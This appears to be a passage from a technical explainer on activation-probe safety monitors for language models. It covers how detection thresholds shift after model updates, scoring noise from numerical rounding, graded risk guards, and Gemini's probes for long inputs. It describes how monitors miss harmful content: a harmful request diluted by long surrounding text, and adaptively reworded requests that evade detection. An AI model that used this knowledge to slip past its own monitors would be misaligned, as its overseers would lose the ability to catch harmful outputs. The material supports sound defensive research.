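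This probably explains some of the misses on high-stakes messages. Gao had only 69 harmless messages for setting that threshold, so he had to use the highest score. The FPR in the test was only 0.7%. For refusals, Gao had 372 harmless cases and could use the twelfth-highest score. More harmless data would let the operator lower the high-stakes threshold without giving up the 95% confidence.

### Near misses or benign-range misses

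Gao reports error rates but no score distributions, so it is unclear how many of the averaging probe's 38 missed cases were near misses and how many were benign-range misses. Four were near misses, because they crossed the 10% threshold and no harmless case did. For the other 34, the main evidence is the AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, which means that at most about 16% of harmful attempts scored below the median harmless attempt. But some cases contributed more attempts than others, so we can't convert this percentage into a number of cases.

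The last-token probe missed 36 harmful cases at the 5% target. Of these, 18 were near misses that scored above the 10% threshold, and so above at least 61 of the 75 harmless cases. The other 18 may or may not have been near misses. If the probe's AUROC of 0.80 uses the same case scores, anywhere from none to twelve of them could have scored below the median harmless case.

A graded monitor could have sent the cases between the two thresholds to a second check. That band contained 18 harmful cases and 14 harmless ones, so a perfect second check would have raised the TPR from 5% to 53%. Combining monitors did not help at the 10% target, where the monitor that used both text and activations caught the same 22 harmful cases as the text-only monitor, with the same number of false alarms.

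## Model updates that move scores across a fixed threshold

Scores moved in Gao's AgentDojo test although the model stayed the same, but replacing the model can also move them, even on the same cases. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. If a new version computes slightly different activations, every score can change, and some cases will cross the threshold although nobody tried to move them.

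*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a November 2026 study by Shire and Kim, measured this for 16 public updates to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe to recognise harmful prompts from the old model's activations and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe or threshold. The results are averages over five versions of each probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

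### Stricter and more permissive monitors

Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons. Here, a monitor counts as stricter if its false positive rate at least doubled and as more permissive if it fell by at least half.

Phase 1 covered seven updates. Six turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into a version that follows instructions, and one replaced a base model with a newer base model. The monitor became stricter in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth its false positive rate rose by a factor of 1.6.

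Phase 2 covered nine updates, nearly all to models that already followed instructions. The monitor became stricter after two updates and more permissive after one. Its false positive rate stayed within a factor of two after the other six.

The phases also differed in prompt format. Phase 1 used plain text throughout, while Phase 2 used each chat model's own format. The lower count in Phase 2 therefore doesn't establish that updates to chat models are safer.

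| Phase and update | FPR after ÷ before | TPR before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% / 79% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| 1: Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% / 68% | 0.920 / 0.921 |
| 1: Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% / 57% | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| 1: Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% / 43% | 0.909 / 0.913 |
| 2: OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% / 90% | 0.973 / 0.976 |
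| 2: Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77% / 84% | 0.981 / 0.981 |
| 2: Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% / 74% | 0.978 / 0.977 |
| 2: Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% / 37% | 0.978 / 0.973 |

Turning the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model caused the largest rise in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, or about one harmless prompt in seven. (The table gives a factor of 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) The TPR also rose, as it did in all ten comparisons where the monitor became stricter, so these monitors raised many more false alarms without missing more harmful prompts.

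An operator would probably notice a fifteenfold increase in false alarms but could more easily overlook a drop in alarms. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. It missed 63% of them, but most of those still scored above the median harmless prompt, since an AUROC of 0.973 means that at most about 5% of harmful prompts can have scored below it. This was the only comparison of its kind, so it doesn't indicate how often updates make monitors more permissive.

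Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, treated a probe as stale if its AUROC dropped by 0.05 or ended below 0.70. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 comparisons, and none of the 18 monitors was stale by those criteria.

Some updates do damage the ranking. Duan tested frozen probes after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Shire and Kim found smaller drops in their LoRA experiments and could not explain the difference.

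### Why a shift leaves the AUROC unchanged

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the two-curve example with a harmful mean of 2, suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score. The threshold of 2.33 is then 1.03 standard deviations above the new harmless mean. The FPR rises from 1% to 15% and the TPR from 37% to 83%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92. These numbers are close to those for the base version of Mistral-7B.

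Subtracting 1 from every score reproduces the permissive result. With a harmful mean of 3, the TPR falls from 75% to 37% and the FPR from 1% to 0.04%, while the AUROC stays at 0.98.

The same shift in scores multiplies the FPR by more at a strict threshold than at a loose one. Adding 0.3 to every score raises an FPR of 1% to 2.1%, but an FPR of 5% only to 8.9%. The looser threshold can still add more false alarms in total, in this example 3.9 per hundred harmless prompts compared with 1.1 at the strict threshold. When Shire and Kim repeated their 18 comparisons with a 5% target, the FPR at least doubled in five of them, compared with ten at their original target.

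### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim tested whether two numbers, the mean and the spread of the harmless scores, account for the change in FPR. They call this the two-moment model, after the statistical term for such summary numbers. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before the update, and the corresponding values μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards.
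2. Replace each old score x with μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀. This gives the old scores the new mean and spread but keeps the shape of their distribution.
3. Count the share of these adjusted scores at or above the old threshold T. That share is the modelled FPR.

If the harmless scores follow a normal curve, the result is:

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

As above, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations with no change in spread raises the FPR from 1% to 15%. A shift of 1.0 alone raises it to 9%, but if the spread also widens by 30%, the FPR again reaches 15%, because the threshold is then only (2.33 − 1)/1.3, or about 1.02, standard deviations above the new mean.

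For Phase 2, Shire and Kim recorded their expectations for the model before they had any test scores. They applied it at seven layers for each of the nine updates, which gave 63 cases. The modelled change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of them (90%), but many of those were easy because the FPR had hardly moved. The model was right in 17 (77%) of the 22 cases where the FPR had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. A version that used only the mean was right in nine of those 22, so the change in spread matters as well.

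In Phase 1, the two-moment model was right for 88% of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, and for 86% of the 120 where the false positive rate had changed. It requires the mean and spread of the scores after the update, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

Safety training may be part of the reason harmless scores tend to rise. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on different kinds of data. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples, and 1.6 times its target with general instructions. The safety examples moved the activations of harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Only about 4% of the length of that movement was along the probe's direction w, and the rest did not affect the score. Shire and Kim present this as an interpretation, and they did only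 one training run for each kind of data.

### A check that needs no new labels

After an update, an operator can run the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold through the new model. These prompts already have labels, so nobody has to judge new ones. Shire and Kim's check takes the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores before and after the update and uses the normal-curve formula to estimate the false positive rate from each pair. It raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half.

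In the 156 Phase 1 combinations, the check caught 92% of the real changes of that size and correctly gave no warning for 90% of the rest. Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of the changes. A general statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores caught 97%, but it also gave a warning for almost half of the combinations where the FPR stayed within a factor of two.

Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well, catching 94% of the changes and correctly passing 89% of the rest. Both methods make errors partly because the samples are small. At an FPR of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach the threshold, so a few more or fewer can double or halve the count. Berlin (2026) estimates in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that an operator needs about 6,400 harmless cases to measure an FPR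 of 1% to within a quarter of its value.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the FPR has moved, the operator can run the same stored prompts through the new model once and choose a new threshold from their scores, without changing the probe. In all nine Phase 1 comparisons, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Harmless prompts not used to set the old threshold worked almost as well, at 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. An operator who wants high confidence of staying below the target, as Gao did, needs a stricter threshold.

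The TPR after re-setting the threshold depends on the new model's activations. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the TPR was 40% before the update and 79% after it at the old threshold. Re-setting the threshold removed the extra false alarms but lowered the TPR to 35%. On another set of prompts, the same update left the TPR at 63% after re-setting, down from 71%. For the other updates, the TPR ended close to its old value or above it.

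Re-setting the threshold can't reveal such a loss because it uses only scores from harmless prompts. Even if an update made harmful and harmless prompts score alike, re-setting would still bring the FPR back to 1%. Berlin, who recalibrates security detectors on harmless data at each release, makes the same point about detectors that no longer work. The operator needs labeled harmful prompts to measure the TPR, and can reuse any kept from before.

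Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the two kinds of damage in artificial data. When all scores shifted by a large amount, a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the difference between the groups shrank relative to the noise, it recovered only 17% to 37%. Re-setting the threshold recovers near misses created by a shift, but benign-range misses remain.

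Even when the average FPR is correct, it can also be too high on particular kinds of harmless prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on ordinary prompts was 1.2 times its old value, but the monitor raised 2.2 times as many false alarms on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), by Tsatsos, likewise found that such probes fail on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and recommends recalibrating the threshold for each new dataset. The stored prompts therefore need to resemble the monitor's real traffic.

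Graded monitoring needs the same maintenance at every threshold, because an update changes what each raw score means. Berlin's method converts raw scores to a fixed scale after each release. On that scale, 0.3 always corresponds to a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and 0.5 to an FPR of 0.1%, so the rules for blocking or reviewing a case can stay the same. In a test on credit card fraud with target FPRs from 10% down to 0.1%, the actual FPRs were within 2.3% of their targets in relative terms. A 1% target, for example, gave 1.02%. The fraud detector had over 59,000 harmless cases for calibration, far more than Shire and Kim's 1,000.

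Extra probes would also need checking after a model update, and their FPRs may change in different directions. Between the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 chat models, the FPR of Shire and Kim's main probe, which averaged activations over the user's message, more than doubled. The FPR of a second probe at the same layer, which read only the last token of the formatted prompt, fell by half. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also helped little, since its FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine Phase 1 comparisons.

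Another possible repair is to leave the threshold alone and convert the new model's activations back into the old model's form. Duan found that, as judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the conversion in Phase 1. One left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine comparisons, and the other did so in six. The operator still has to measure the FPR after this repair.

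### Numerical noise without an update

Scores can change slightly even when the model's weights do not, because rounding during computation depends on the number format and the batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same inputs with different formats and batch sizes and counted how often a probe's yes-or-no output changed. The study covered 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which classified film reviews as positive or not and text messages as spam or not.

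When the probes read the last token of the input, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Both runs had processed the same text, so rounding was the only difference. The figure was 2.8% when the probes read the twentieth token of the model's reply.

Most of that increase came from differences in the replies. A model picks each token by comparing the scores of possible tokens, and rounding can change which one ranks first when the top scores are nearly tied. After one different token, the rest of the reply may differ too. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first token in 2.1% of cases. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases.

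Khatri then separated the replies that matched at every recorded position from those that did not. At the twentieth token, 0.15% of verdicts changed among the matching replies and 12.9% among the others. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no replies and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

The noise pushed some scores up and others down, whereas most of the updates in Phase 1 pushed scores in one direction. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts changed from no to yes and 6,813 from yes to no. Resetting the threshold can't correct changes that go both ways. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the average change in accuracy was 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

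Khatri's tasks were fairly easy and used the probes' ordinary yes-or-no boundary. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they run at low false-positive rates on harder cases, where scores lie closer to the threshold. The batch sizes (4 to 16) were also small for a commercial service. For monitors that read a model's replies, Khatri recommends either software that gives the same result at any batch size or a second, fixed pass over the finished text before the probe scores it. Otherwise, an operator who reruns a conversation to investigate an alarm may get a different reply and no alarm.

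## Safety models that report a degree of risk

Nearly all the probes described so far learned from yes-or-no labels, which don't show how to rank the cases in between. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which trained probes of this kind to detect harmful text, lists this as a limitation because real deployments may need finer risk scores. Three systems from 2026 give such scores, but each measures something different. The SafeAtlas Guard score mostly reflects how much other safety models agree that something is unsafe. The FlexGuard score reflects how serious the harm is, and the ProbGuard score is the chance that an unfinished reply will turn out unsafe.

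### SafeAtlas Guard and its five levels

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained SafeAtlas Guard to judge images, requests about an image, and a model's responses to those requests. The guard is a vision-language model with 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The team first trained it to name one of five safety levels, then froze it and trained a small neural network on its activation at the last token. This network is a probe, but it reads the guard's activations rather than those of the model being protected, so an operator has to run a second model.

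The training set has 1.5 million examples. Three existing safety models labelled the requests and responses. One uses the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, and the other two use only safe and unsafe, so there are 12 possible combinations. The team sorted these into five levels, from "safe core", where all three labels are safe, to "unsafe core", where all three are unsafe. Among requests that already had safety labels from other datasets, the share labelled unsafe in those datasets was 2.7% at the lowest level, then 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5%.

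These levels measure agreement among the three models, not how serious the request is. A request for help stealing a bicycle gets the top level if all three classify it as unsafe, while a much worse request in ambiguous words could get a middle level.

The network that produces the score is called an ordinal head, because it treats the levels as an ordered scale. It works as follows:

1. The network turns the activation into a single number r, which is higher for greater risk.
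2. Training also sets four cut points between the five levels, β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄.
3. The chance that the case is above level k is σ(r − βₖ), where σ is the sigmoid function.
4. Subtracting neighbouring chances gives the probability of each level. For level 3, this is the chance of being above level 2 minus the chance of being above level 3.
5. The expected level μ is the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities. The final score is 100 × (μ − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 100.

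For example, suppose a request has a 95% chance of being above level 1, an 80% chance of being above level 2, a 50% chance of being above level 3 and a 15% chance of being above level 4. The five levels then have probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 15%. The most likely level is 4. The expected level is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 1.40 + 0.75 = 3.4, so the score is 100 × (3.4 − 1)/4 = 60.

All four chances depend only on r, and each rises with r. Two inputs with a score of 60 therefore have the same probabilities for all five levels, so the head can't distinguish a clearly middling case from one that could be either harmless or very dangerous. Like any single score, r can stay the same when the activation changes, so adding levels doesn't recover a benign-range miss.

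Because the borders between levels are vague, the team softened the training labels. A case labelled level 4 counts as 54% level 4, 22% level 3, 22% level 5 and nearly 2% level 2. A head that matched these softened labels exactly would score the five levels at about 8, 26, 50, 74 and 92.

### How much the graded labels add

Wang and colleagues measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of alarms that are correct. The 8-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 81.2% over 11 outside tests, compared with 76.8% for the best existing guard that could be run on all of them. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many harmful cases the guard would catch at an FPR of 1%.

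The team also trained the same underlying models in simpler ways. Yes-or-no training gave an average F1 of about 68%, training on all five levels raised it to between 78% and 79%, and adding a continuous score raised it to between 80% and 81%. Most of the gain came with the graded labels, but the yes-or-no version was trained only on the two extreme levels, so it had less data and none of the disputed cases, which are the hardest. A fairer comparison would keep the disputed cases and give them yes-or-no labels.

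To calculate F1, the team had to use a threshold to convert each score into a yes-or-no label. The thresholds that worked best on validation data ranged from 20 to 65, depending on the test. A score of 50 was above the threshold in ten of the 11 tests but below it in the other, a moderation benchmark from OpenAI.

Small differences in score mean little. Five people compared 600 pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called them equal:

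| Difference in score | Higher-scoring item judged riskier | Judged riskier or equal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 71.9% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 97.3% |

### FlexGuard: severity for different rules

One platform may remove sexual content that another permits. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as a guard whose score could serve several such policies. The model, also called FlexGuard, reads text, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 100. The scoring rules divide this range into five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. They take into account how clear the harmful intent is, how complete the harmful action is and how widely the harm would spread. A strict platform sets the threshold at 20 and allows only benign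 content, while a moderate one sets it at 40 and a loose one at 60.

The test set, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, half of each benign. A language model drafted the severity labels, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Ding and colleagues compared FlexGuard with existing guards, giving each open yes-or-no guard its best threshold for every level of strictness.

Qwen3Guard, a yes-or-no guard, had an F1 of 83.0% on prompts under the strict policy but only 67.1% under the loose one. FlexGuard had 84.0% and 78.3%. Qwen3Guard was almost as good as FlexGuard at separating benign prompts from the rest, but much worse at separating the most severe prompts from milder ones. Averaged over the three policies, FlexGuard had an F1 of 81.8% on prompts, compared with 77.3% for its closest competitor, the language model Doubao-1.8, and 80.3% on responses, compared with 77.4%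 for GPT-5.

FlexGuard's advantage nearly disappeared on public benchmarks with yes-or-no labels. FlexGuard and the looser setting of Qwen3Guard both scored 84.0% on prompts, and on responses FlexGuard scored 88.3% to Qwen3Guard's 87.6%.

A continuous output alone doesn't produce this advantage. Training the same model on yes-or-no labels gave an average F1 of 64.3% on FlexBench prompts. Replacing those labels with random scores, low for safe cases and high for unsafe ones, gave 64.6%. Scores based on the severity rules and adjusted to fit the original labels gave 77.9%, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 81.8%.

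Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean adjusted to fit each case's safety label. They rescale draft scores to 0–40 for cases labelled safe and 40–100 for cases labelled unsafe, so a draft score of 70 becomes 28 if the label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. A final score of 60 describes severity and doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

### ProbGuard: the chance of an unsafe reply

The same opening words can lead to a safe reply or an unsafe one. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to estimate the chance of an unsafe reply from the first few tokens. For each training example, they stopped a model after 5 to 15 tokens, let it finish the reply 16 times with random variation, and had another model judge each reply. If four of the 16 replies are unsafe, the guard learns to output 0.25.

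ProbGuard takes as input the request and, for each token of the reply so far, the 50 most likely choices with their probabilities. Because it doesn't read hidden states, the same guard can work with different language models.

The team trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on another 3,000 prompts, with three language models and 13 other monitors for comparison. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a monitor's estimate and the measured share of unsafe replies, where 0 is perfect. In one typical test, ProbGuard scored 0.014, the best existing monitor 0.115 and a linear probe 0.548. A constant estimate of 0.5 would score at most 0.25, so the probe was probably measuring something else, such as whether the request was harmful.

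Much of ProbGuard's lead seems to come from its training target, the share of unsafe replies. In the same test, a version with a simpler, token-based input scored 0.016 after training on that target, and a version that used hidden states scored 0.089. The existing monitors had not been trained to predict this share, so the comparison favours ProbGuard.

Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard against six kinds of attack meant to make Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, answer harmful requests. When ProbGuard could stop the reply after ten tokens, the average success rate fell from 54% to below 1% on one set of requests and from 38% to below 1% on another. Huang and colleagues report no false positive rate with these figures. The attacks targeted Qwen3-8B rather than ProbGuard's score. The main experiments on SafeAtlas Guard and FlexGuard also did not include attempts to lower the guard's score.

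### Whether activations grow with degree

A guard model can learn to produce graded scores from graded labels, but an ordinary probe would measure a concept's strength without such labels if activations moved further along the concept's direction as it became stronger. Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested whether they do by changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

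The researchers first found a direction for each of 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, by subtracting the average activation for stories about one concept from the average for stories about the other. They then gave the models messages in which a user reported taking between 1,000 and 9,000 mg of Tylenol, and measured how closely the activation just before the reply pointed along each direction. They did the same for ibuprofen and cough syrup, and used a message about walking a number of steps as a control.

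The selected directions responded more strongly as the drug doses rose, and hardly responded to the number of steps. But for each model, the team had picked the two directions out of 1,036 that showed this pattern most strongly on these same messages. They compared them with one random direction, though the best of 1,036 random directions would have been a fairer control. The result shows that researchers can find a direction that tracks dose after seeing the responses, but an operator has to choose a monitor's direction in advance.

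Another test by Scherbakov and colleagues avoids this problem. They found a direction by comparing five-star with one-star product reviews, then checked where two-star and four-star reviews fell along it. The averages for the four groups were in the right order at every layer of the model, although individual reviews may still be out of order. This supports Řeháček and colleagues' finding, from medical questions, that a direction built from extremes can place intermediate cases.

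Other work on emotions suggests that intensity (arousal) is harder to read than pleasantness (valence). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main directions of variation among 171 emotions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 for valence in two open models. For arousal, the highest correlation was 0.21 using stories written by one model and 0.45 using stories written by another.

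Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, matched Anthropic's figure for arousal only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which used a model that reads images, activations explained 73% of the variation in valence and 30% of the variation in arousal. Arousal is only a rough stand-in for degree, because these studies mostly compare different emotions, such as calm and rage, rather than mild and severe cases of the same emotion.

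A model's stated ratings can flatten as the stakes grow, even if its activations do not. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel. When nine chat models rated each sum separately, the ratings rose roughly as a power of the sum, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, a tenfold larger sum multiplies the rating by only about 1.6. When two of the models rated many sums together, the exponents were 0.87 to 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the sums. The experiment did not test safety ratings, but FlexGuard and similar guards also rate one case at a time, so their scores might compress differences between serious cases.

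*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides material for a more direct experiment. It contains 192 short stories that evoke strong emotions without naming them, and 48 moderate versions of the same kinds of situation. In a strong story about rage, for example, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. Activations should be weaker for the moderate stories if they measure intensity, and about the same for both if they only identify the emotion. Keeman states both predictions but does not test them.

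### Acting on a graded score

The main objection to graded scores is that operators eventually have to act on them, and any rule for doing so brings back a threshold. All three teams applied a threshold when they measured detection. FlexGuard's moderate policy allows a case that scores 39 but not one that scores 41, although the difference may mean nothing.

A probability at least gives a reason for where to put the threshold. Suppose a response prevents harm worth b in a harmful case and does damage worth c in a harmless one. If p is the chance that the case is harmful, the response is worthwhile when p × b > (1 − p) × c, or:

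p > c/(b + c)

Milder responses can start at lower scores. In an invented example, a block that prevents 10 units of harm when it is right and causes 10 when it is wrong is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 50%. A human review that prevents 8 units when it is right and causes 1 when it is wrong is worthwhile above 11%. This calculation needs a calibrated probability, which ProbGuard is designed to produce, and an estimate of how serious the harm would be, which is closer to what FlexGuard gives.

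Defenders of graded monitoring can also reply that less is lost when a score just misses a threshold if the monitor has several mild responses rather than one severe one. For example, a case that scores just below the threshold for a block still gets a review. Gemini's two thresholds follow this idea, and Ding and colleagues recommend human oversight of borderline cases, though they do not test it.

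Graded responses reduce the protection lost at each threshold, but the total loss may be no smaller than with a single block. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and something lowers them all by 10. With a single block at 60, the tenth of cases that scored between 60 and 70 lose all their protection. With responses at 20, 40 and 60 that each add a third of the protection, three tenths of cases lose a third each, so the average loss is the same. Graded responses do better if several small losses are less harmful than one complete loss, or if a mild response triggers a check that can restore the block.

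They can also do better because a mild response can afford a higher false positive rate. In the two-curve example, suppose a monitor sends cases above 1.28 for a further check, limits the model's answer above 1.64 and blocks it above 2.33:

| Mean score of harmful cases | At least checked | At least limited | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 37% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% | 9% |
| 0 (same as harmless cases) | 10% | 5% | 1% |

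If the harmful mean falls from 2 to 1, the monitor blocks only 9% of harmful cases, but 39% still get at least a check. However, the monitor also checks 10% of harmless cases. If the mean falls to 0, the extra responses don't help.

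## Gemini's probes: long inputs and two thresholds

A harmful input can score like a harmless one even when a probe responds strongly to the harmful part, because the surrounding text dilutes the score. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longest test inputs had about a million tokens, mostly code, with one harmful request at the start, at the end or between two blocks of code.

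Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs. The training set had 3,175 examples, and adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive.

### From token scores to one score

A linear probe gives every token its own score, and the simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

Suppose an input has 10,000 tokens. The 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and the other 9,980 score −1. The mean is (100 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.99, compared with −1 if all the tokens were harmless. If the means of harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a monitor with an FPR of 1% would catch about 1.4% of such requests. The input is a benign-range miss even though the concept is plainly active in those 20 tokens.

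An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. It learns which tokens should count for more and gives each token a weight of e^a, where a is a number calculated from the token's activation. If a is 6 higher for the harmful tokens in the example, each counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one, and the combined score is 1.7. If the same request is among a million tokens, the harmless ones outweigh it again and the score falls to −0.95. An attention probe can therefore work well on short inputs and fail on much longer ones.

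Using a maximum avoids this problem. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. In the example, the score is 5 however much harmless text surrounds the request. Averaging over ten tokens also limits the effect of one odd token. With equal weights, a single 5 among nine scores of −1 gives an average of −0.4, whereas a maximum over single tokens would give 5.

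An automated search led to a similar result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the team kept use maximums over the tokens.

### Fewer misses and more false alarms

| Monitor | Misses, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Misses, short inputs | Weighted error, all tests |
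|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
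| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The monitors differed much less on short attacks than on long ones. On long inputs, the mean linear probe flagged 0.9% of the harmful cases and 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished them.

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both monitors use a linear probe trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The first takes the mean, while the second keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token and uses the highest value this average reaches. This change cut the miss rate on long inputs from 99% to 2%, so the activations must have contained the information that was lost in the mean.

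False alarms on long inputs rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, because a monitor that uses the maximum score raises a false alarm if any position crosses the threshold, and a long text has more positions. If each position in a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 10,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a text of a million tokens has a 63% chance. The same arithmetic applies when a monitor checks an agent many times. The running-average monitor also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

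The selected probe avoided most of this problem. It flagged ten of 812 long harmless inputs, compared with four for the mean linear probe and none for the attention probe. It made more mistakes on harmless questions about cybersecurity, flagging 6.7% of single messages and 11.5% of multi-turn conversations. Some of these questions, such as one about how intruders carried out a well-known data breach, are hard to tell from attacks.

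Other misses had little to do with length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, about twice Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate. It missed 42% of requests reworded adaptively to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

### Setting the threshold by weighting errors

Kramár and colleagues did not fix a false-positive rate in advance. They gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on a separate set of validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a miss had a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question had a weight of 2. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the threshold minimised:

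(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate)/55

Under this rule, lowering the FPR by one percentage point offsets a rise of up to ten percentage points in the miss rate. For example, a threshold with an FPR of 1% and a miss rate of 10% has a weighted error of 1.8%. A higher threshold with an FPR of 0.3% and a miss rate of 15% has a weighted error of 1.6%, so it scores better under the rule even though it misses 50% more attacks. False positives get more weight because harmful requests are very rare in real traffic.

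The team had first given misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. The results under both weightings show how many attacks scored close to the threshold:

| Selected design | FPR, ordinary short inputs | FPR, long inputs | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses weighted 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Misses weighted 5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

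The lower threshold caught about half of the missed short attacks and more than two thirds of the missed long ones, which had scored just below the higher threshold, while the FPR stayed near 1% or below. The comparison is not exact, because the team trained 100 versions of each design from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Changing the error weights may therefore have changed which version was kept as well as the threshold.

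### Two thresholds and a second model

Lowering a single threshold turns every newly flagged harmless case into a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues' cascade avoids this by using two thresholds. It clears cases that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one, and uses a prompted language model to classify the rest.

The simplest version places the two thresholds at equal distances from the probe's ordinary threshold, rather than around the median score as in McKenzie and colleagues' routing rule. Equal distances are not ideal, because a wrong clearance and a wrong flag have different weights. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the two thresholds separately:

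1. They rank the validation cases by probe score and begin with the language model deciding all of them.
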